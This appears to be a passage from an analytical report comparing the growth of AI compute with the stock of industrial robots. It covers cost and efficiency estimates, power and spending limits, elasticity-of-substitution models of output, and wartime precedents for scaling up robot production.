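| Part | Growth a year | How it is derived |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (C) | 2.6-fold | Chip sales |
| Useful output per unit of compute (h) | 1.8-fold | 4.6 / 2.6 |
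| Efficiency of models (m) | 4.9-fold | 13 / (1.49 × 1.8) |
| Tasks of a fixed standard | about 23-fold | Product of the three |

The result is rough. The 13-fold figure depends on what AI companies charge, so a change in their profit margins would look like a change in efficiency. Epoch AI reports price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Using 9-fold instead of 13-fold would reduce the total from about 23-fold to 16-fold. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train models to do well on the kinds of question the benchmarks contain.

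The 13-fold yearly fall in cost is for a fixed level of performance that AI has already reached. Someone who always uses the newest and largest model will not see their costs fall that quickly.

The best models are also still improving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September, had scored 166. Nobody has a reliable way to convert this eight-point gain into hours of human work.

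High scores do not guarantee useful work, either. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. No model met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This matters for any count of AI workers, because if a model gets most of a project right but a person has to find and fix its mistakes, a thousand more copies create a thousand more projects to check. A small gain in reliability could then add more useful labour than a large gain in speed.

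### MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse built their 2025 estimate of AI research effort from similar parts, treating training and running models separately. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much compute to train their largest models, and better algorithms make that compute about three times as effective. Effective training compute therefore grows more than tenfold a year. These gains produce better models, or smaller models that are as good as last year's large ones.

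The 25-fold growth in the number of copies comes from the figures for running models. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not multiply this by the growth in effective training compute. Smaller, equally good models are one of the main reasons running costs fall, so multiplying would count much of the training progress twice.

The 2026 data fit their figures well. For the fall in running costs, the fair comparison is the 13-fold estimate divided by 1.49, or about 8.7-fold, because growth in compute is already counted in its own row.

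| Component | MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for running models | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given ability | 10-fold | about 9-fold |
| Number of equally able copies | 25-fold | about 23-fold |
| Compute for training the largest models | 4.5-fold | 5-fold (range 4 to 6) |

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because MacAskill and Moorhouse took much of their evidence from earlier work by Epoch AI. But another year or more of data has not shown the growth rate to be badly wrong.

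Treating copies of a model as equivalent to human researchers is much harder to defend. Twenty-five times as many copies means 25 times as much research effort only if each copy can do a researcher's job, or a fixed part of it. In an October 2026 article for Epoch AI, David Owen and Lynette Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development. For now, the 25-fold figure measures growth in the supply of capable assistants.

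The starting point, which nobody has measured well, matters as much as the growth rate. If AI now contributes as much research effort as 1 percent of the world's human researchers, it would match all of them in about 17 months at 25-fold growth a year, or in just under three years at fivefold growth. If it contributes only a hundredth of that effort, matching them would take almost three years even at 25-fold growth.

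Figures for actual use show faster growth but are a weaker guide to the long run. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. That pace would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, which the world's chips could not support. The researchers can increase their use so fast because they started with a small share of the available capacity. In another October article for Epoch AI, Jason Li and Lynette Bye calculate that the AI compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and ask whether there will be enough work for them.

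### What could slow compute growth?

AI compute is physical equipment, so its growth depends on factories, power stations and investors.

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI found that the main shortages in 2025 were in fast memory and in advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a single unit. Demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Shortages like this limit growth now, but they also raise prices and give suppliers a reason to expand.

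Electricity looks like a harder limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Its compute has grown about fourfold a year and its power capacity threefold, so its compute per kilowatt has risen by about a third a year. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, it would reach about 2 billion H100-equivalents. Even with the same yearly gain in efficiency, those chips would need about 550 gigawatts, compared with 20 to 25 gigawatts for the chips sold by the end of 2025.

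Data centres are not expected to get that much power. The International Energy Agency expects their demand to double by 2030, and 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). American grids matter most, because about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the power available to AI grew fivefold between 2025 and 2030, the same gain in efficiency would allow compute to grow about 1.8-fold a year. So compute is unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster or AI companies find a great deal of power that the agency's forecast doesn't include.

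Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's output. The computing power a dollar buys grows by about 49 percent a year, so spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year to keep sales of compute growing 2.5-fold a year. Spending would then reach around $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 percent of the world's current output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five biggest spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were already on course to be investing more than their businesses earn in cash by the third quarter of 2026. Once they do, they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings.

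Revenue from AI could pay for some of this. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Still, Epoch AI doubts that leading developers' compute can keep growing about fourfold a year unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

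Those developers can outpace the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI gives an example where the top two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

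Even after a slowdown, compute would grow faster than industrial robots for many years. If spending stopped rising after 2026 and chips kept improving at their recent rate, the stock of compute would still nearly double in 2027 and grow by about 70 percent in 2028, based on the projection in the earlier table. More efficient models would further increase AI's output without new chips.

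## Can the two growth rates be fairly compared?

The two growth rates can be compared only to a limited extent. AI compute is growing faster than the number of robots on every available measure, but the size of the difference depends on what is being counted. The usual figures measure the performance of chips but only the number of robots.

At 2.5-fold growth a year, AI compute multiplies by about 98 in five years. At 9 percent growth, the stock of industrial robots multiplies by about 1.5. The ratio of compute to robots therefore rises by a factor of

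(2.5 / 1.09)^5 ≈ 63

At the end of 2025 the world had about four H100-equivalents for every industrial robot. At these growth rates, it would have about 250 per robot by the end of 2030. The starting figure means little on its own because it depends on which chip is the unit. Counted in A100s, an older and weaker Nvidia chip, it would be almost 13. The 63-fold rise is the same whichever chip is used.

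The 63-fold rise in the ratio of compute to robots over five years assumes that compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If a shortage of electricity held compute growth to 1.8-fold a year, the ratio would rise only about 12-fold. The growth rate of robots matters much less. If it were 6 percent a year instead of 9 percent, the ratio would rise 73-fold.

### Compute is physical too

AI chips come out of factories and need buildings, cooling and power stations, so a comparison of compute with robots is partly a comparison of one kind of machine with another. To find out how fast the physical part is growing, we can split the compute in newly sold chips into three terms:

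C = N × (W / N) × (C / W)

Here N is the number of chips and W is the most power they can draw, so the terms are the number of chips, the power per chip and the compute per watt. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for January to September 2025, and comparing them with the same months of 2024, gives growth of

2.8 ≈ 1.3 × 1.6 × 1.4

Chip sales rose from about 6.0 million to 7.7 million, or 1.3-fold. The rest of the growth came from better chips, but they are better partly because they use more power. Nvidia's B300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 and can draw 1,400 watts, twice the H100's 700.

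The split is approximate because the 2024 power total leaves out 750,000 of Amazon's older chips, for which Epoch AI has only a speculative sales estimate and no power figure. If we also drop those chips from the count, the number of chips grew about 1.5-fold.

The table compares the growth of AI hardware with that of industrial robots. The AI stock figures count chips sold since 2022 and cover the year to the end of September 2025. The robot figures cover the whole of 2025.

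| What is counted | Growth in new units | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 2.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Power of AI chips | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Number of AI chips | 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Number of industrial robots | 1.11-fold | 1.09-fold |

The number of new AI chips each year is growing three to four times as fast, in percentage terms, as the number of new robots, a far smaller gap than in the headline figures. The total stock of chips still doubled in a year, from about 9 million to 19 million, because so few had built up in earlier years. If makers kept selling about 10 million chips a year, the stock would grow by roughly 50 percent the next year and 35 percent the year after.

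Power is probably the better measure of how much physical infrastructure AI needs, since every extra gigawatt requires generators, transformers and cooling. It has also grown quickly over a longer period than the sales data cover. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their power doubled each year. According to its data centre research, the record for a single site has risen faster since mid-2024, with power doubling every 10 months and compute every seven.

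The 63-fold figure shrinks with these other measures. If AI's power doubled every year and the number of robots grew 9 percent a year, the ratio of power to robots would rise about 21-fold in five years. If the number of chips grew 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the ratio of chips to robots would rise two- to fivefold over the same period.

Industries that build physical equipment don't always grow slowly. One that has to pour concrete and string power lines has been doubling every year, while robot makers have grown by about 10% a year.

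Buyers can install AI hardware in bulk, an advantage that robots lack. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's data centre database hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, and companies have taken the largest of them from empty land to operation in under two years. Factories install industrial robots in much smaller batches, and each batch has to be fitted to a particular production line.

### Robots have no H100-equivalent

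A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, but a new robot counts as one robot whatever it can do. If a maker doubled the speed and skill of its robots and sold the same number, the official stock would be the same. The 9 percent figure therefore probably understates growth in physical labour capacity.

For the total capacity of the robot stock to grow as fast as compute, each robot would have to become about 2.3 times as productive every year. Longer hours could not contribute much to this, because a robot that works 80 hours a week can only roughly double its hours before it is working around the clock.

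Extra speed has limited value for industrial robots. They already excel at repetitive work that demands millimetre precision at high speed, as the International Federation of Robotics noted in May 2026. A faster arm on an assembly line also has to wait for the slower machines on either side of it.

Robots have far more room to improve in skill, because they still can't do most manual jobs. The magnetic wall-climbing robots that grind and inspect a tank's welds do the work of a whole crew, but each counts as one robot, just like an arm that moves boxes from one belt to another.

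There is no agreed measure that combines such differences. A useful one might be the hours of human work that a robot can replace in a week at an acceptable standard. Until someone collects that figure, researchers who want a fair comparison have to either count robots and chips, which ignores most of the improvement in chips, or compare quality-adjusted chips with unadjusted robots and state that this overstates the gap by an unknown amount.

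### How much of the gap is money?

Companies are spending far more on AI than on robots. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. The federation published this figure in January 2026, before its count for 2025, so it probably refers to 2024. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 60 times as much. It also reports that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle cost $35 billion, about twice the world's annual spending on industrial robots.

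The 60-fold ratio overstates AI's lead a little, because the AI total includes buildings, servers and power equipment. Epoch AI's estimates imply that buyers spent about $135 billion on AI chips alone in the first nine months of 2025. That is a rate of $180 billion a year, about 11 times the value of the robots.

The price of a robot arm is also only part of the cost of using one, since it needs tools, safety equipment and an engineer to set it up. If those extras tripled total spending to $50 billion, AI spending would still be 20 times as large.

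Shifting a small share of AI spending to industrial robots could narrow the gap. The $16.7 billion works out at about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots installed in 2024. At that price, 5 percent of AI spending, or $50 billion, would buy about 1.6 million robots a year, on top of the 600,000 that factories already install. The stock of robots would grow by nearly 40 percent in the first year instead of 9 percent, or by about 18 percent if extras tripled the cost of each robot. Additions of compute would fall by only about 5 percent.

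Spending the entire trillion on robots would pay for more than 30 million of them in a year, though manufacturers couldn't make that many today. The world would have to add roughly that number to match South Korea's robot density.

A lasting change in spending would affect the ratio of compute to robots more than a single transfer would. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has been rising by about 70 percent a year. If spending on industrial robots rose that fast from 2025 and prices stayed the same, factories would install about 8.5 million robots in 2030 and the stock would reach about 23 million, 4.5 times its present size. The ratio would then rise about 22-fold by 2030 instead of 63-fold.

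Most of the remaining gap comes from prices. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grows 70 percent, a dollar has to buy about 47 percent more compute each year, or about seven times as much after five years. That annual rate is close to the average since 2023, but faster than the roughly 30 percent that Epoch AI gives as the historical rate. The average price of a humanoid fell by a fifth in the year to mid-2026, which suggests that robots can get cheaper too, but their prices would have to keep falling, and at a faster rate, to match chips.

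Differences in spending explain much of the gap between the two growth rates, and demand helps explain those differences. AI companies buy chips because customers are waiting to buy what the chips produce. Many factory owners who bought twice as many robots would have no work for the extra ones. Subsidies could therefore increase the number of robots by much more than the amount of work they do.

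The causation could run the other way if robots became much more capable. Denain and Rivière expect that capital would "essentially no longer be a constraint" once robots were useful for a huge range of tasks, and that factories and parts would be the limit instead. Today's difference in spending is a poor guide to what would happen then.

### Better software for machines that already exist

A conventional factory robot repeats a stored sequence of movements, which works as long as every part arrives where the programmer expected it. A general-purpose robot model is an AI model that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pack this box", and computes the movements needed. Such a model might let an existing robot arm do jobs that nobody had programmed step by step. Developers can copy the model to any number of suitable robots at almost no cost, so physical labour capacity could rise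 sharply before anyone built another machine.

More efficient models give AI compute this kind of boost, and counts of AI cognitive labour include it. A fair comparison should allow for the same effect in robots.

Good software can also make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière give the example of Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models and has performed high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. Tesla, by contrast, has put roughly 50 motorised joints in each hand of its humanoid, Optimus. If a simple gripper is enough for most jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing, far more of the world's existing robot arms could be upgraded, and new robots need fewer scarce parts.

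Denain and Rivière do not give success rates for those tasks, and a robot that can demonstrate a task may still fail too often to be useful at work. In a job with 10 steps, a robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the whole job only 60 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it 90 percent of the time. Even a robot that completes a one-minute task 99 percent of the time would fail about 14 times in a 24-hour day. That might be fine for sorting parcels, where a person can pick up what the robot drops, but not for a car assembly line, where one failure can hold up everything behind it.

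The robot industry expects the change to be gradual. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics predicted wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years. Safety is one reason for the delay. A robot that repeats one movement is fairly easy to test, but a robot that decides how to move might do something its testers never saw. The federation warned in January 2026 that this autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex, and that robots still have to meet international safety standards.

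On the other hand, IFR reports that easier programming and integration are already making robots cheaper to deploy and attracting new kinds of customer. This can increase adoption even where the robots' abilities stay the same, because a small firm that can't afford a specialist programmer may be able to afford a robot that doesn't need one.

### Which machines could benefit?

Humanoids and quadrupeds probably have the most to gain from better software. Their bodies suit many tasks, and poor software is a large part of why most humanoids do so little. But there are too few of either for an upgrade to matter much yet. Even if every humanoid made in 2025 became as useful as a factory robot, that would be like adding 0.3 percent to the stock of industrial robots.

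Driverless taxis are the easiest to upgrade. Waymo corrected a fault across its fleet with a software recall in December 2025, and a company that can do that can add an ability the same way, though the cars would still only carry passengers and goods. Drones with enough computing power on board could learn to navigate or find targets without a pilot. Cheap drones last such a short time that replacements could bring new software to most of the stock even without updates.

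Robot vacuum cleaners, which manufacturers produce by the tens of millions, would gain little from better software. It can help them steer around a chair, but they can't move the chair because they have no arm.

Industrial arms are the hard case, and they matter most because there are 5 million of them. Many are mechanically capable of other jobs. An arm that welds car doors could sort parts with a camera and a different tool. But it is fixed to one spot on a line that needs its welds, and it is already good at welding. The best candidates are arms that stand idle for part of the day, or that handle goods whose shape and position vary.

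The difference in age between robots and AI compute also makes their growth rates harder to compare. Under the federation's 12-year rule, more than half of the robots in service at the end of 2025 dated from before 2022, while buyers had acquired more than 90 percent of the world's AI compute within the previous two years. Older arms often lack cameras and force sensors, and their controllers may not accept commands from an AI model.

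Some robots would also need a visit from a technician, because controllers that a factory keeps off the internet can't be upgraded remotely. If all 5 million robots were suitable and each took a technician one day, 10,000 technicians would need about two working years to upgrade them.

The likely gain from better software is therefore useful but limited. If software doubled the useful output of one industrial robot in five, the capacity of the whole stock would rise by 20 percent, equal to about two years of growth at the present rate. Doubling the output of every robot would equal eight years of growth. AI compute, growing 2.5-fold a year, doubles in nine months.

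## What limits output when thinking is abundant and machines are scarce?

If AI can plan far more than machines can carry out, output depends on how easily extra thinking can replace physical work. A warehouse with ten robots can use better planning software to shorten their routes, but eventually it will need more robots to move more goods.

Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The key number here is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when prices change. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the cost of machine work relative to thinking makes firms use about 5 percent less machine work per unit of thinking. With an elasticity of zero, they can't swap at all, just as a shoemaker who sells shoes in pairs can't replace left shoes with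 right ones.

### A worked example

Let C be cognitive labour and P physical labour, with equal weights and both starting at 1. The standard formula for output, Y, is

Y = (½C^r + ½P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

and σ is the elasticity. Suppose C grows 2.5-fold a year, like AI compute, and P grows 9 percent a year, like the stock of industrial robots. After five years C is 98 and P is 1.54. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and

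Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/P) = 2 / (1/98 + 1/1.54) ≈ 3.0

Extra thinking can only shrink the term 1/C, which is already close to zero. With unlimited thinking, output would be 2P, or 3.08. If σ is 1, the formula becomes

Y = √(C × P) = √(98 × 1.54) ≈ 12

and there is no ceiling.

| Elasticity | Output after five years | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
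| 0.75 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | none |

The shortage of machines takes a while to slow growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 52 percent in the first year, when thinking is still fairly scarce, and by 11 percent in the fifth. After that, output can grow barely faster than the stock of machines.

At this elasticity, the growth rate of thinking also makes little difference to output. If C grew 23-fold a year, which is the rough estimate for growth in AI's output of fixed-standard tasks, Y would reach 3.08 instead of 3.03. With an elasticity of 1, Y would rise more than 3,000-fold. It is very hard to believe that an economy could grow that much in five years, which is a reason to doubt that an elasticity of 1 could hold over so wide a range.

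The example unrealistically assumes that AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work, when people still do most of both. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, starts from a world labour force of 3.6 billion people, compared with 5 million industrial robots. If total physical labour grew by only 1 percent a year, the five-year ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be about 2.1 instead of 3.1.

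### The case for tight limits

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheap, and spending moves to whatever is still expensive to produce. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Eventually machines do almost every task, but people still earn about two-thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential.

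Economists call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much an economy would gain if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

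(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, unlimited amounts of it would raise output by about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5, and would multiply it by 3.4 at 0.75. The same formula gives the ceiling in the worked example, where s is a half. Unlimited thinking doubles output there, and the growth in machines multiplies it by a further 1.54.

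Their simulations let machines take over more tasks over time, including research tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to differences in how seriously they take weak links.

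### How low is the elasticity?

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity between cognitive and physical labour. Economists instead use estimates of how easily capital (machines and buildings) replaces workers. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a preferred average of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. *GATE* uses another review's range of 0.45 to 0.87, with a default of about 0.61. In the worked example, elasticities from 0.3 to 0.87 give a twofold to ninefold rise in output.

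These estimates may not apply to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, borrows similar estimates and warns that they concern traditional capital. The estimates also measure how well capital replaces workers, not how well chips and robots, which are both capital, replace each other.

Spending on computers is more relevant evidence. If the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes very abundant should earn a smaller share of income, because its price falls faster than its use grows. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many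 transistors as people had in the 1970s, but does not make the owner 100 million times as productive.

But most of that decline came before the boom in AI spending, which is now growing much faster than the economy. The boom doesn't refute the weak-link view, because spending can rise even with a low elasticity if AI keeps taking over new tasks. But it shows that the history of ordinary computers may be a poor guide. An elasticity below 1 still looks like the better assumption for the next few years, though how far below is very uncertain.

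### How thinking could loosen the limit

Even with a low elasticity, thinking can help by getting more out of each machine. An engineer might redesign a product so that it takes 20 steps to assemble instead of 60, or replace a physical crash test with a simulation. If e is the amount of physical work each machine gets done, compared with today, the formula for an elasticity of 0.5 becomes

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/(e × P))

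For output to rise 12-fold in five years, as it does with an elasticity of 1, e would have to rise a little more than fourfold, or about 34 percent a year. Much of the argument about elasticities is therefore an engineering question of whether abundant thinking could make the average machine four times as productive within five years. Better software for existing robots would probably supply only part of that gain.

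Over longer periods, production methods have changed a great deal. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which people once did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. This supports both sides, since improving machines adds little when the set of automated tasks is fixed but much more when the set grows. The 87 percent figure is shaky, though, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks machines had taken over and when, and because the figure drops to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1.

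Moving people and equipment to the tasks that limit output also helps. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, imagine that AI can do 90 percent of tasks in practically unlimited amounts. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises tenfold if everyone who did the other 10 percent carries on as before. If all the people and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, each of these gets ten times as much input, and output rises 100-fold.

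That one assumption makes a huge difference, and the 100-fold case requires all workers and equipment to be able to switch tasks. A laid-off accountant can learn to install solar panels, but a chip factory can't be switched to making gearboxes. *GATE* lets users assume either that workers switch tasks freely or that they never switch, and its documentation notes that studies of past economic shocks typically find substantial obstacles to switching. Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that such growth would need an enormous supply of AI. If AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if AI could do everything.

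They also consider limits on energy and land, but neither would stop growth soon. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They take the difficulty of automating physical work more seriously, calling it "among the more compelling reasons" to doubt explosive growth, by which they mean growth of at least 30 percent a year. They still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, partly because the last tasks that machines take over are the most valuable ones. Automating those tasks removes the bottleneck that was holding back the rest of production.

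In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects to the assumption that production needs a fixed set of tasks, and expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The disagreement depends mainly on how wide a range of tasks AI can take over. Past machines took over one kind of task at a time, so many tasks always remained. An AI that could control almost any machine might take over the remaining tasks much faster, though it would still need the machines to do them.

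The number of machines would not keep growing at 9 percent a year in such a world either, because investors would have a strong reason to stop buying chips and start building machines. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, after five years an extra unit of physical work adds nearly four times as much output as it did at the start, while an extra unit of thinking adds about a thousandth as much.

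### Models that separate thinking from physical work

*GATE* cannot answer this question because it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. Its documentation calls this distinction likely to be "particularly consequential", given how slowly AI has progressed in the physical world. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1, so a shortage of machines slows output but never caps it.

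Two models have a more suitable structure. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), every machine needs a person or an AI to operate it, and physical capital and cognitive input complement each other. AI can eventually replace the human operators but not the machines. Chips count as physical capital alongside robots, so a data centre uses up investment that could have gone into a factory. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise lets "artificial labour" replace human labour and then combines the total with physical capital. How tightly machines limit output in such models depends on the elasticity the modeller picks.

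Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines, while things people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models how this could make physical work take longer to automate than cognitive work. In its main example, AI can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92, but this assumes that compute grows by only about 22 percent a year. In the example, all cognitive work requires about 10 times the starting level of compute, and all physical work about 100 million times. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach those levels after about 2.5 and 20 years, and the gap would shrink from about 80 years to less than 18.

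Neither set of dates is a forecast, because the thresholds are assumptions and compute is unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for two decades. The model also assumes that physical automation requires only enough compute to control the machines, which leaves out the time it takes to build them.

### Research that needs experiments

Abundant thinking could ease all these limits by leading to better machines, but inventing those machines often requires physical work too. Aghion and colleagues show that if some steps in producing an idea remain hard to speed up, they can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research.

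Suppose a battery project takes 100 weeks: 30 weeks of reading, design and analysis, and 70 weeks of building and testing cells. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 70 weeks, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI also chose tests well enough to halve the number needed, the project would take 35 weeks, making it almost three times as fast. Running the remaining tests side by side would save more time but require more testing machines.

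Fields differ in how much they depend on physical experiments. Mathematicians need no laboratory, but engineers designing a robot's gearbox have to find out whether it survives years of use. They can speed up wear tests with heavier loads, but they eventually have to check the results against gearboxes that have aged normally. Developing robot software also requires costly data on physical tasks. *GATE* leaves data out, which could make its automation dates too early, according to its documentation.

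So the fourfold rise in output per machine would probably come unevenly. Better schedules and layouts could arrive within months because they need little testing, while new kinds of motor or robot hand would take longer.

### Total output and one actor's power

A limit on the whole economy's output need not limit one group in the same way. GDP includes everything from haircuts to steel, so it can grow 100-fold only if the supply of nearly all goods and services expands. A group seeking power only has to carry out the physical tasks its plan requires. If a small share of the existing robots can do those tasks, a worldwide shortage would hardly constrain the group.

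Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damage to a single essential link can do a lot of harm. Building a power grid takes millions of coordinated physical tasks, but an attacker might need only a few to shut it down.

For plans that do require broad industrial strength, a group with abundant thinking can sometimes match a rival with ten times its machines. If the production function has an elasticity of 0.5, a group with 98 units of thinking and one unit of machine work produces about 2.0 units of output, while a rival with one unit of thinking and ten of machine work produces about 1.8. But if the rival increases its thinking to ten units, its output rises to 10. The group's advantage therefore depends on keeping others from using AI, because a rival that already has the machines can catch up by buying computing time.

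Time pressure makes the limits tighter. Most estimates of the elasticity describe how firms adjust over years, as they redesign products and retrain workers. An army that runs out of drones this week has no time for these changes, and a better plan will make up for only some of the missing drones.

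## How fast could robot production grow if demand jumped?

Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work, manufacturers could probably make a few million humanoids a year within three years, up from about 16,000 in 2025. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd roughly estimates that converting car factories could raise production to a billion a year within five years.

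Denain and Rivière assume that humanoids, or robot arms on moving bases, can suddenly do most of the manual tasks that people do. They also assume that demand for these robots is almost unlimited and that funding is not a constraint. Ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories, without help from superintelligent AI. The estimate also leaves out robots that build more robots, which would matter only after many capable robots were already at work.

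### Past demand shocks

The table gives Denain and Rivière's figures for six earlier surges in demand. The last column shows the growth rate after each surge divided by the rate before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
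| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Soviet tanks are at the low end of that range and American fighters are at the high end. The range excludes rubber, which is far above it, and drones, which are slightly below it.

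Rubber can reasonably be left out because the American industry started from almost nothing, so its early growth rates were bound to be high, and it still took four years to build with massive government funding. Drones are harder to leave out because they are the only robots in the table. But the 1.32-fold figure is close to the growth of drone production of all kinds, and far below the tripling that Ukraine planned for its own purchases in 2025, so it may reflect the whole drone market more than what a country at war can do.

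Wartime growth also lasted for years and stopped only when the demand did. A jump in demand for useful robots could be larger than any of these shocks, but robot makers would have to persuade their suppliers to expand, without the power a government at war has to order a car company to make tanks.

### What the same acceleration would do for robots

Suppose demand jumps at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, with output doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, yearly output would be between

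200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

which they round to 10 to 30 million. The same method gives 15 to 60 million quadrupeds.

The top of the humanoid range requires production to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than any case in the table. A more cautious method uses the growth rates that followed the shocks without multiplying them. If humanoid production grew as fast as artillery shell production did, it would reach about 1 million a year by the end of 2030. It would reach about 4 million at the growth rate of American fighter production and 18 million at that of American tank production.

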